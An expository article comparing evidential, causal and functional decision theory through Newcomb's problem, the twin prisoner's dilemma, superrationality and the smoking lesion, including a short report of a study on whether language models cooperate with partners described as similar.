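# Test problems that separate rival decision theories

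## Newcomb's problem and the rules the test cases compare

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility. For each available act, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (its utility) by its probability, and adds up the products. She then takes the act with the largest sum. Most decision theorists accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use. In everyday choices, the disagreement rarely changes which act is best by this method, so philosophers have invented cases, many of them far-fetched, in which it does. The best known is Newcomb's problem.

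The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The Predictor, a being with a long record of forecasting such choices, has already forecast hers. It put the million into box B if it expected her to take that box alone, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The agent knows all of this, and that nothing she does now can change what is in box B.

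Nozick did not specify how accurate the Predictor is. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that his agent only has "enormous confidence" in the Predictor's skill, then supplies a number for its calculations. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which introduced the newest of the three theories compared below, sets the accuracy at 99% and uses dollars as units of utility. The calculations assume this accuracy, whether or not any being could predict people that well.

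### Two calculations, two answers

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to work the problem is to treat the agent's choice as evidence about what box B contains. If she one-boxes, the Predictor very probably foresaw it and filled box B, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, the Predictor very probably foresaw that and left box B empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in one place and the correct $990,000 in another.) On average, 99 out of 100 one-boxers get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing, while 99 out of 100 two-boxers get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000.

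The other way starts from the fact that the money is already in box B or already absent. Let q be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. An agent who is sure she will two-box should set q at 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing worth $10,000. If she were sure she would one-box, she should set q at 0.99, which would make two-boxing worth $991,000 and one-boxing worth $990,000.

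Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a Cambridge University Press book, most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's version, which weights each payoff by the agent's degree of belief in it conditional on her performing the act. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance.

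Dominance looks like the safer of the two principles because it needs no probabilities, but whether it favors an act depends on how one divides up the states. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* contrasts two tables. In the first, the columns stand for what the Predictor forecast, and two-boxing pays more in both. In the second, they stand for whether the Predictor is correct or mistaken. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Anyone who argues from dominance therefore needs a reason for using the first table. The usual reason is that the agent's act has no causal influence on the forecast but, once the forecast is made, determines whether it was correct. This is a good reason for someone who already holds that causal influence is what matters in a choice. A one-boxer can answer that the forecast is not independent of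 the act in the sense that concerns her, because the probability of a full box is 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

The first calculation also doesn't require a highly accurate Predictor. Let p be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, or $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when p is above 0.5005, so a Predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. With other prizes, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the sure sum to the big one. If the Predictor is 99% accurate and the big prize is still $1,000,000, the sure sum in box A would have to exceed $980,000 before this calculation favoured taking both boxes.

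The two calculations recommend different choices only if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. A high overall hit rate does not guarantee this gap, because the Predictor must be accurate about each kind of chooser. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box and the Predictor fills box B for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but two-boxers find the million as reliably as one-boxers do, so both calculations favour taking both boxes.

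### Three rules

The two calculations correspond to two general theories. Allan Gibbard and William Harper compared them in 1978 as two kinds of expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares use their formula, which covers both. The value of an act is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability in the hypothetical situation where the agent performs the act. The theories differ in how they construct that hypothetical situation. Below, U is utility, E is the expected value, a is the act, x is whatever the agent has observed, and the vertical bar means "given that".

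- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | act = a, observation = x].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observation = x].
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(x) = a)], where F is the agent's own decision procedure and F(x) its output on the input x.

An EDT agent evaluates an act by supposing she has learned that she performs it. She holds fixed only what she has already observed, and updates her beliefs about everything that correlates with the act, for whatever reason. This calculation gave $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing. EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she won't perform. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability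 zero are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares leave such acts out of the comparison, with the odd result that an agent's prior certainty about what she will do can determine what EDT recommends. The figures above assume that she gives each act a nonzero probability.

Causal decision theorists object that supposing we learn an agent did something is different from supposing she does it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who side with them on this point, use the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we should guess that she had a reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she in fact picked up the $100, she would have been $99 poorer had she picked up the $1 instead. An evidential theorist can reply that the agent knows whether she has seen such a man, and that once she conditions on what she knows,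 EDT also recommends the $100 bill. One use of the test cases is to check how widely this reply applies.

The operator do(...) in the second formula expresses the causal theorist's supposition as an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and changes its effects but not its causes. Judea Pearl developed the idea for causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, though CDT does not depend on them. To evaluate one-boxing, a CDT agent imagines taking only box B and considers what that would cause. Her character, the Predictor's study of it, the forecast and the contents of the box are not effects of her choice, so she leaves their probabilities unchanged. The second calculation therefore kept q constant, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

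FDT keeps the intervention but applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent supposes that the procedure gives a different output and works out what would follow. This difference matters wherever the same procedure, or a faithful model of it, runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Both will show 7336, though neither acts on the other, because each display depends on the sum. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that two systems that compute the same function would both behave differently if its output were different. Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case, as when a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows. Coincidental similarities don't count. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen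 to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

In functional decision theory (FDT), the Predictor must have a model of how the agent decides in order to forecast her so well, and that model reaches the same answer she does except when the Predictor makes a mistake. When an FDT agent imagines her decision procedure returning "one box", she therefore also imagines a 99% chance that the Predictor forecast this and filled the box, so she expects $990,000. If she imagines it returning "two boxes", she expects $11,000. She holds fixed everything that does not depend on what her procedure computes, and she does not assume that her choice sends a signal back in time.

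| Rule | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | box B alone |
| CDT | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | box B alone |

EDT and FDT assign the same expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem, so the problem cannot distinguish them by itself. They differ when an act is correlated with an outcome for reasons that don't involve a model of the agent's reasoning, such as a gene that inclines people both to a habit and to a disease. An EDT agent uses a different probability of disease depending on whether it takes up the habit, while an FDT agent uses the same probability either way.

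FDT has a weakness that the other two theories lack. What a procedure returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if it returns "one box", supposing that it returned "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. No one has a satisfactory general account of what would follow from such an impossibility, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. Their formula works only if someone supplies a map of which things depend on which computations, and they describe deriving that map from evidence as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They add that people manage this sort of reasoning tolerably well in practice, since mathematicians reason without trouble about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be nearly certain what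 her procedure will return and must still imagine it returning something else.

The same disagreement applies to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each theory has its own dominance principle, because "holding everything else constant" means something different under each. If we hold the link between procedure and forecast constant, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that the appeal to dominance restates CDT and gives it no independent support. This seems right as a reply to Nozick's two-boxer, but most people find the causal version of dominance obvious before they have heard of any theory, and a critic has to explain why.

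### Acts and policies

The agent can also choose a *policy* instead of a single act. A policy assigns an act to each observation she might make, so with two possible observations and two acts there are four policies. Usually, the best policy assigns to each observation the act that will look best after she makes it, so choosing a policy leads to the same acts as choosing after each observation.

Sometimes the best policy requires an act that loses money when the time comes to do it. Suppose a neighbour who is about to emigrate lends her car only to someone she unfailingly foresees will spend $40 on refilling the tank, and the loan is worth $200 to the borrower. Once he has had the car, refilling the tank only loses him $40. But the policy of refilling it if she lends him the car is what gets him the loan, and it leaves him $160 ahead.

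A borrower who re-evaluates his options after each observation will keep the $40, so he will never get the car. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best by her beliefs before the observation, and keeps to it afterwards. She still responds to what she observes, since her policy may prescribe different acts for different observations, but she does not re-rank the policies in light of it.

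In the formulas for EDT and CDT, the observation x comes after the bar, meaning that the agent takes it as given while she compares acts. In the formula for FDT, x appears only as an input to the procedure. The FDT agent asks what would happen if her procedure returned a when it received x, and the answer may include that it would never have received x. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks whole policies, though they say that this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

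For a CDT agent, Newcomb's problem already contains a conflict between the best plan beforehand and the best act at the time of choice. Suppose that, before the Predictor has studied her, someone offers her a device that will bind her to one-boxing. Accepting it would cause the Predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. Her expected winnings would rise from $11,000 to $990,000, so CDT implies that she should pay up to $979,000 for the device. Once the Predictor has left, CDT then implies that she should pay up to $1,000 to be rid of it. Binding oneself in advance to an act one may later not want to perform is called *precommitment*, and several of the best-known cases depend on whether a rational agent should need it. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that she does and see no fault in a theory whose advice changes depending on when she consults it.

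### What makes a case a test

Most choices don't separate these theories. If everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it, then E[U | act = a], E[U | do(act = a)] and E[U | do(F = a)] are equal, and the three theories give the same advice. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella learns nothing about the weather from her own decision. A case can separate the theories only if at least one of these equalities fails.

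The first link is between what an act causes and what it indicates. A *Newcomb-like problem* is a choice in which the act is evidence about something it does not cause. Breaking this link makes EDT and CDT recommend different acts. FDT gives the same recommendation as EDT if the correlation exists because some other system models or duplicates the agent's reasoning, and the same as CDT if the correlation is merely statistical. The second link is between the best act now and the best policy beforehand. A case can break it by letting the agent see something that she would not have seen, or would have seen less often, had she been disposed to respond differently. EDT and CDT may then recommend the same act while FDT recommends another, as they would in the case of the neighbour's car.

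A fair comparison also requires that the agent understand her situation. An agent who believes she is playing draughts when the game is chess will play badly whatever theory she follows, so her losses are not evidence about how she reasons. The cases therefore stipulate that the agent knows the set-up, the payoffs and the Predictor's record.

Philosophers then judge the theories by two standards. One is intuition, by which a theory loses credit if it recommends an act that seems plainly foolish. This standard has not produced agreement on Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from the 2020 round, the latest, of a large poll of professional philosophers, reports that 31.2% of 1,071 respondents favoured one-boxing, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 30.8% gave some other answer, with a few endorsing both options. Another 714 people, two in five of all who took the survey, skipped the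 question or said they did not know the problem well enough. Specialists favoured two-boxing more strongly. A breakdown posted as *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Among those who chose a side, 22% of the specialists were one-boxers, compared with 44% of respondents as a whole. Studying the subject may convert people to CDT, or people with causal intuitions may be more likely to study it. A single poll cannot show which explanation is right, and 48 is a small group.

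The other standard is how well a theory's followers fare. Yudkowsky and Soares give it priority, and measure it by the average utility an agent can expect from facing the same problem repeatedly. One-boxers do far better on that measure, averaging $990,000 to the two-boxers' $11,000. Causal decision theorists do not dispute these figures, but reply that the Predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that the comparison is between agents whose boxes had different contents. Among agents whose box B has the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

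## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both inform than if both keep silent. Causal theorists say that two-boxers end up poor in Newcomb's problem because the Predictor rewards irrational people. They cannot give quite the same explanation when an agent faces a prisoner's dilemma with her copy, because the only other party is trying to win money for herself.

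In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and each cares only about her own winnings. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the twin's are symmetric.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
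|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Defecting dominates, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. Becoming updateless would not change this, since her policy has no effect on her twin's policy either. Precommitment would help only if it came before the copying. If the copying duplicated a device that bound her to cooperate, she would win $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Once the twin exists, a device that binds only her costs her $1,000.

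An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's. If the two choices are certain to match, she would learn from cooperating that her twin cooperates too and she will get $1,000,000, and from defecting that her twin defects too and she will get $1,000. She therefore cooperates.

An FDT agent reaches the same two figures through different reasoning. She and her twin run the same procedure, and she is working out what it should return. Its output will be the same in both rooms, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

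### Lewis's argument that this is Newcomb's problem

CDT recommends defecting by the same calculation it uses to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He describes a prisoner's situation by three conditions: she can take a thousand dollars or leave it; she may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will; and she receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

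Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions but replaces the third with the condition that the agent receives the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis drops the inessential parts of this. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, because a machine could pay out based on the result of a process that would justify one. One such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her situation to see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model or a pattern of beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

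| Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| The $1,000 in box A | The $1,000 a player gains by defecting |
| The $1,000,000 that may be in box B | The $1,000,000 she gets if the other player cooperates |
| The Predictor's forecast | The other player's choice |
| Taking box B alone | Cooperating |
| Taking both boxes | Defecting |
| The Predictor's accuracy | The probability that the players choose alike |

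If Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are equivalent, anyone who takes one box should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and anyone who takes both should defect. Lewis himself would defect even if he were certain that both players would decide alike, because defecting leaves him a thousand dollars better off whatever the other player does. He also used the equivalence against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to learn from, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

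Others, such as Leslie (1991), drew the opposite lesson. Leslie imagines having a double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is as good as causation for guaranteeing that things get done. He complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

Lewis's defence of defection relies on the claim that the twin will match the agent's choice but would not change her own if the agent chose differently. This is an odd thing to suppose of an exact copy in a deterministic world, because it requires the agent's act to be independent of the process that produces both acts. The copying that the case stipulates would then fail at the moment of choice. FDT keeps the copying intact but has to suppose that a fixed procedure returns something it does not return. Neither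 supposition could be true in the case as described. But the causal one gives the agent a chance of $1,001,000 that she knows she does not have, which makes defection harder to defend here than two-boxing against a Predictor who is sometimes wrong.

### How often the players must match

Neither EDT's recommendation to cooperate nor Lewis's argument requires an exact copy. Let p be the probability that the twin does what the agent does, and suppose p is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and defecting has one of $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. These are the same as the expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing with a Predictor of accuracy p, so EDT recommends cooperating, like one-boxing, when p exceeds 0.5005.

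Lewis's condition allows the probability of a match to differ depending on whether the agent cooperates or defects. EDT cooperates if the average of these two probabilities exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

As with the Predictor's hit rate, a high overall rate of matching is not enough to make EDT recommend cooperating. Suppose two strangers each have a 99% chance of defecting, for unrelated reasons. They match about 98% of the time. But if one cooperates, the chance that the other does is still only 1%, so cooperating has an expected value of $10,000 and defecting $11,000, and EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does. Lewis's average here is one half, just short of what EDT requires for cooperation. J. Howard Sobel argued in 1985, from cases with this structure, that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Lewis had already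 allowed for dilemmas in which the two theories agree. He called them versions of Newcomb's problem too, since they meet his three conditions, though they can't be used to tell the theories apart.

In 2013, José Luis Bermúdez raised a more ambitious objection, that a case cannot be both a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem. To see the dilemma as a Newcomb problem, he argued, a player must be highly confident that the other player is a reliable replica of her. She then cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, but a prisoner's dilemma requires all four outcomes to be real possibilities.

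The best reply is that Lewis never required high confidence that the players will match. If the chance of matching is 60%, EDT and CDT already disagree, and each player still has a 40% chance of a mismatched outcome, which is too large to ignore. The objection also fails to separate the two problems when matching is certain, because a Predictor who is never wrong removes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's table, just as an exact copy removes two here. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also concludes that Bermúdez's argument fails.

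Bermúdez later argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice between two players with their own aims, while the Predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the outcome. This difference affects how a player estimates what the other will do. She may know, for example, that the other prisoner has read Lewis and agrees with him. But the payoffs and the absence of causal influence are the same in both problems, and once she has settled on her probabilities, none of the theories compared here uses any further information about the other party's motives.

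### Imperfect copies

For EDT, a poor copy is one whose choice correlates less with the agent's. FDT needs the twin's choice to depend on the agent's own procedure, and it is less clear how that dependence changes as the copy gets worse. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imperfection weakens it without eliminating it. One pocket calculator's output is still a good guide to another's, even though either may have a fault.

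Suppose the agent is unsure only whether the twin runs her procedure. Let s be the probability that the twin does, and assume that otherwise the twin decides on unrelated grounds. By cooperating, the agent gives up a sure $1,000 and raises her chance of the million by s, so FDT recommends cooperating when s is above 0.001. If a twin deciding on unrelated grounds would cooperate half the time, s = 0.001 makes the probability of a match 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold. On this reading, the argument for cooperating weakens gradually as s falls and fails only when s reaches 0.001.

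The calculation does not help an agent who knows that the procedures differ. Suppose the copying made the twin slightly more cautious, so that the two still agree in 95 choices out of 100, for largely the same reasons. FDT's formula sets the output of F, the agent's procedure. Strictly, the twin now computes a different function, G, and changing F's output does not affect G's. The argument for cooperating would then fail if the procedures differed at all, and FDT would defect. One could instead say that F and G share most of their steps, and that a change in a shared step would affect both. The argument would then weaken gradually as the procedures diverged. This is clearly closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares intend, since they apply FDT to a Predictor who has only a mental model of the agent. But their formula takes the map of dependences as given, and they provide no rule for deciding when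 two procedures overlap enough to be connected on it.

The problem can also arise when both agents run the same procedure, because they rarely receive identical inputs. If the agent's door has a 1 on it and her twin's has a 2, the procedure could defect behind door 1 and cooperate behind door 2. The agent behind door 1 would profit from running it. But if she picks a policy before she learns her number, that policy offers her an even chance of $1,001,000 or nothing, an expected $500,500, compared with $1,000,000 for cooperating behind both doors. Ranking whole policies therefore restores cooperation, provided she ranks them as if she did not know which door was hers. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that choosing policies instead of acts can matter in some problems with several agents.

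Two choices can also be linked without copying. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate by proving what the other will do, even if they are written quite differently.

### Superrationality

In *Scientific American* in 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players' choices can be linked even if the players are not copies of each other. If a problem has one rational answer, he reasoned, all rational players who recognise one another as rational will find it. Since they will all choose alike, each should pick the act that is best if everyone picks it, which in a prisoner's dilemma is cooperating. He called this way of thinking *superrationality*.

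Hofstadter also tried the problem on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which would have paid each defector $43 and each cooperator $15. Each would have earned $57 if they had all cooperated and $19 if they had all defected. Clever people with similar educations evidently choose alike less reliably than copies would.

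A causal theorist can also accept Hofstadter's premise that rational players all choose alike but reject his conclusion that they should cooperate, since perhaps they all defect. The argument for cooperation requires a player to treat her own choice as evidence of what rationality requires. A player who is still undecided about what it requires may reasonably do this, because her conclusion is evidence of what others like her will conclude. But a player convinced that rationality requires defecting would regard her own cooperation as a mistake, which is no evidence that another rational player will make the same mistake. This objection doesn't apply to a copy, which shares the agent's mistakes as well as her reasons. Lewis noticed this point in an earlier argument by Lawrence Davis about partners who are alike in being rational. Lewis observed that they might equally be alike in being irrational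 in the same ways.

### Language models told about their partner

Many AI agents run on the same underlying language model, so in practice an agent can face a partner that reasons as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether nine models cooperate more when they learn that a partner is similar. They told each model to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and said that the partner's decision-making was some percentage "similar" to its own. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

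When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it did, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never above that. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

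The scores at which the models switched to cooperating fit the calculations above. In this game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gains a player 1 point and cooperating gives the partner 2, so r is one half. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff at scores above 75% if the score is the probability of a match, and above 50% if it is the probability that the partner shares one's procedure and would otherwise defect. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating without raising the points a cooperator gives up, three of the five models they retested moved to nearly full cooperation at scores of only 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference, as one would expect if the models were comparing expected points.

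Some of the cooperation had no such basis. In another test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how a partner will choose. Only two of the five models discounted the score, and even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it was 100%.

The experiment is good evidence about how these models respond to a claim of similarity, but Kundu and colleagues say they are unlikely to settle whether the models ought to respond that way, since a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect at any similarity score. The models also learned to reason from human writing, which includes arguments for cooperating with one's twin, so their agreement is only weak independent support for those arguments. Pairs that cooperate do earn more than pairs that defect, but Lewis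 could have predicted this and still defected.

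## The smoking lesion and other common-cause cases

EDT and FDT agree about the Predictor and the twin. To separate them, a case needs a correlation that does not come from a model or copy of the agent's reasoning. The correlation usually comes from a common cause, a condition that makes people more likely to perform an act and separately brings them something good or bad.

The standard example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot observe or change whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

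| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with new labels. Refraining replaces taking only box B, smoking replaces taking both boxes, and cancer replaces the empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the observation that an EDT agent can also reuse her probabilities from Newcomb's problem. If all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same values as one-boxing and two-boxing, so EDT recommends refraining. EDT would recommend refraining even if the correlation were much weaker. Because the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, it only has to be a little over a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers.

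A CDT agent smokes, because her chance of escaping cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000.

FDT also recommends smoking, because a lesion is not a model of anyone's reasoning. The calculation takes some care, since the lesion affects what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. These are two different procedures, and the agent cannot tell which one she is running. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and t the probability that the procedure without the lesion would smoke. For an agent who in fact likes smoking, the two options are worth:

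- smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + t × $1,000)
- refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + t × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of $1 million, and the $990,000 is that of a 99% chance. Smoking comes out ahead by p × $1,000 rather than the full $1,000, because the other procedure controls what she does if she lacks the lesion. The gain is $500 at p = 0.5 and is positive for any p above zero.

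Nearly everyone thinks that refraining is the wrong choice here, and causal theorists have used this against one-boxing. They argue that if it is foolish to give up $1,000 for good news about a lesion, it is equally foolish to do so for good news about a box. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. One would bind her to one-box before the Predictor makes its forecast, and the other would bind her to refrain from smoking before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it raises her chance of getting $1 million, and refuse the second because it costs her $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer. A CDT agent who can commit early enough therefore treats a predictor and a lesion differently. A causal theorist can still say that the difference disappears once the forecast is made, but the analogy with smoking alone no longer shows that one-boxing is foolish.

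### Is the correlation real?

Suppose everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics. Then nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion and the belief that made them refrain is false. If they learned this, those who liked smoking would start, and the correlation would return. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that for the statistics to be true, the EDT agent must live among people who choose by some other method, and she must not know that she differs from them.

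EDT advises against smoking only if the agent is unaware of her own desires, which Ellery Eells considered unrealistic. According to his "tickle defence", the lesion causes smoking by producing an urge, which the agent can notice before she chooses. Once she knows whether she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT allows her to smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Their abstract still lists it among the problems where FDT beats EDT, a success that should count for little if they are right about the case. They prefer to test EDT with XOR blackmail, in which a truthful extortionist exploits even an EDT agent who knows herself perfectly.

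The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT, offers a repaired version of the smoking lesion. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but does not know it. Carriers smoke whether they follow EDT or CDT, while non-carriers who follow EDT refrain because refraining shows that they lack the gene. The correlation therefore survives in a population of EDT agents, and the non-carriers give up a harmless pleasure without any benefit.

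The agent in this version still doesn't know her own desires. The post argues that she doesn't have to, because decision theory requires her to choose what is best by her beliefs and desires, and she may do so without being able to describe them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks self-knowledge is part of rationality. It is less convincing for an agent who calculates, since she needs to know something about her desires to enter the $1,000 in her table.

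### Solomon's problem and the kitten

The verdicts in these cases depend on how the common cause influences a decision, which writers often leave open. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post defending EDT, raises the question of whether the cause changes the agent's decision theory, her desires or her information. The cause could also act later, between her decision and her movement.

Solomon's problem comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He has learned that a lack of charisma often leads kings to have such affairs and often leads to revolts that depose them, but that the affairs do not cause the revolts. He does not know whether he has charisma, and he cares more about his throne than about the woman. EDT recommends abstaining, and CDT recommends sending for her. FDT agrees with CDT,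 because Solomon's charisma does not depend on what his decision procedure returns.

Solomon already knows that he desires another man's wife. If a lack of charisma led to affairs only by making kings desire other men's wives, his desire would already be evidence that he lacks charisma. The affair would add no further evidence, so even EDT would permit it. The theories disagree only if charisma affects what a king does about his desire, perhaps through his self-control or the way he weighs reasons.

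*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) replaces the lesion with a parasite, because real smoking is widely known to cause cancer. The toxoplasmosis parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it adds 1 unit of utility, and illness subtracts 10. Half of all people have the parasite. Infected people pet the kitten 80% of the time, and uninfected people 20%.

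By Bayes' rule, the agent's chance of infection is 80% if she pets the kitten and 20% if she doesn't. Under EDT, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT recommends not petting. CDT keeps the chance of infection at 50% either way, which makes petting worth −4 and not petting −5. CDT therefore recommends petting, as does FDT, since the parasite does not model her. The example is less distracting than smoking, but the tickle defence applies equally well because the parasite acts on desire.

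Everitt and colleagues also add an earlier choice, in which the agent can pay a doctor 4 units to remove any infection. If she doesn't go, she may meet a kitten. Two versions of EDT disagree about this choice. An agent who treats only her next act as evidence values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so she goes. An agent who treats her whole policy as evidence takes the fact that she would refuse to pet a kitten as a sign of health. She values staying away at about −3.5, so she doesn't go. CDT doesn't need two versions, because an intervention provides no evidence about its own causes.

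The figure of −3.5 depends on an arbitrary detail. In the model, agents who fall ill without meeting a kitten still make a second choice between "yes" and "no", though it has no effect. Each answer is assigned a probability of 50%. If "no" had a probability above about 62%, the agent who considers her whole policy would see the doctor too.

### A cause that acts after the decision

Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. It would not help an agent with this lesion to know her desires. Ahmed answers that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends trying, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this.

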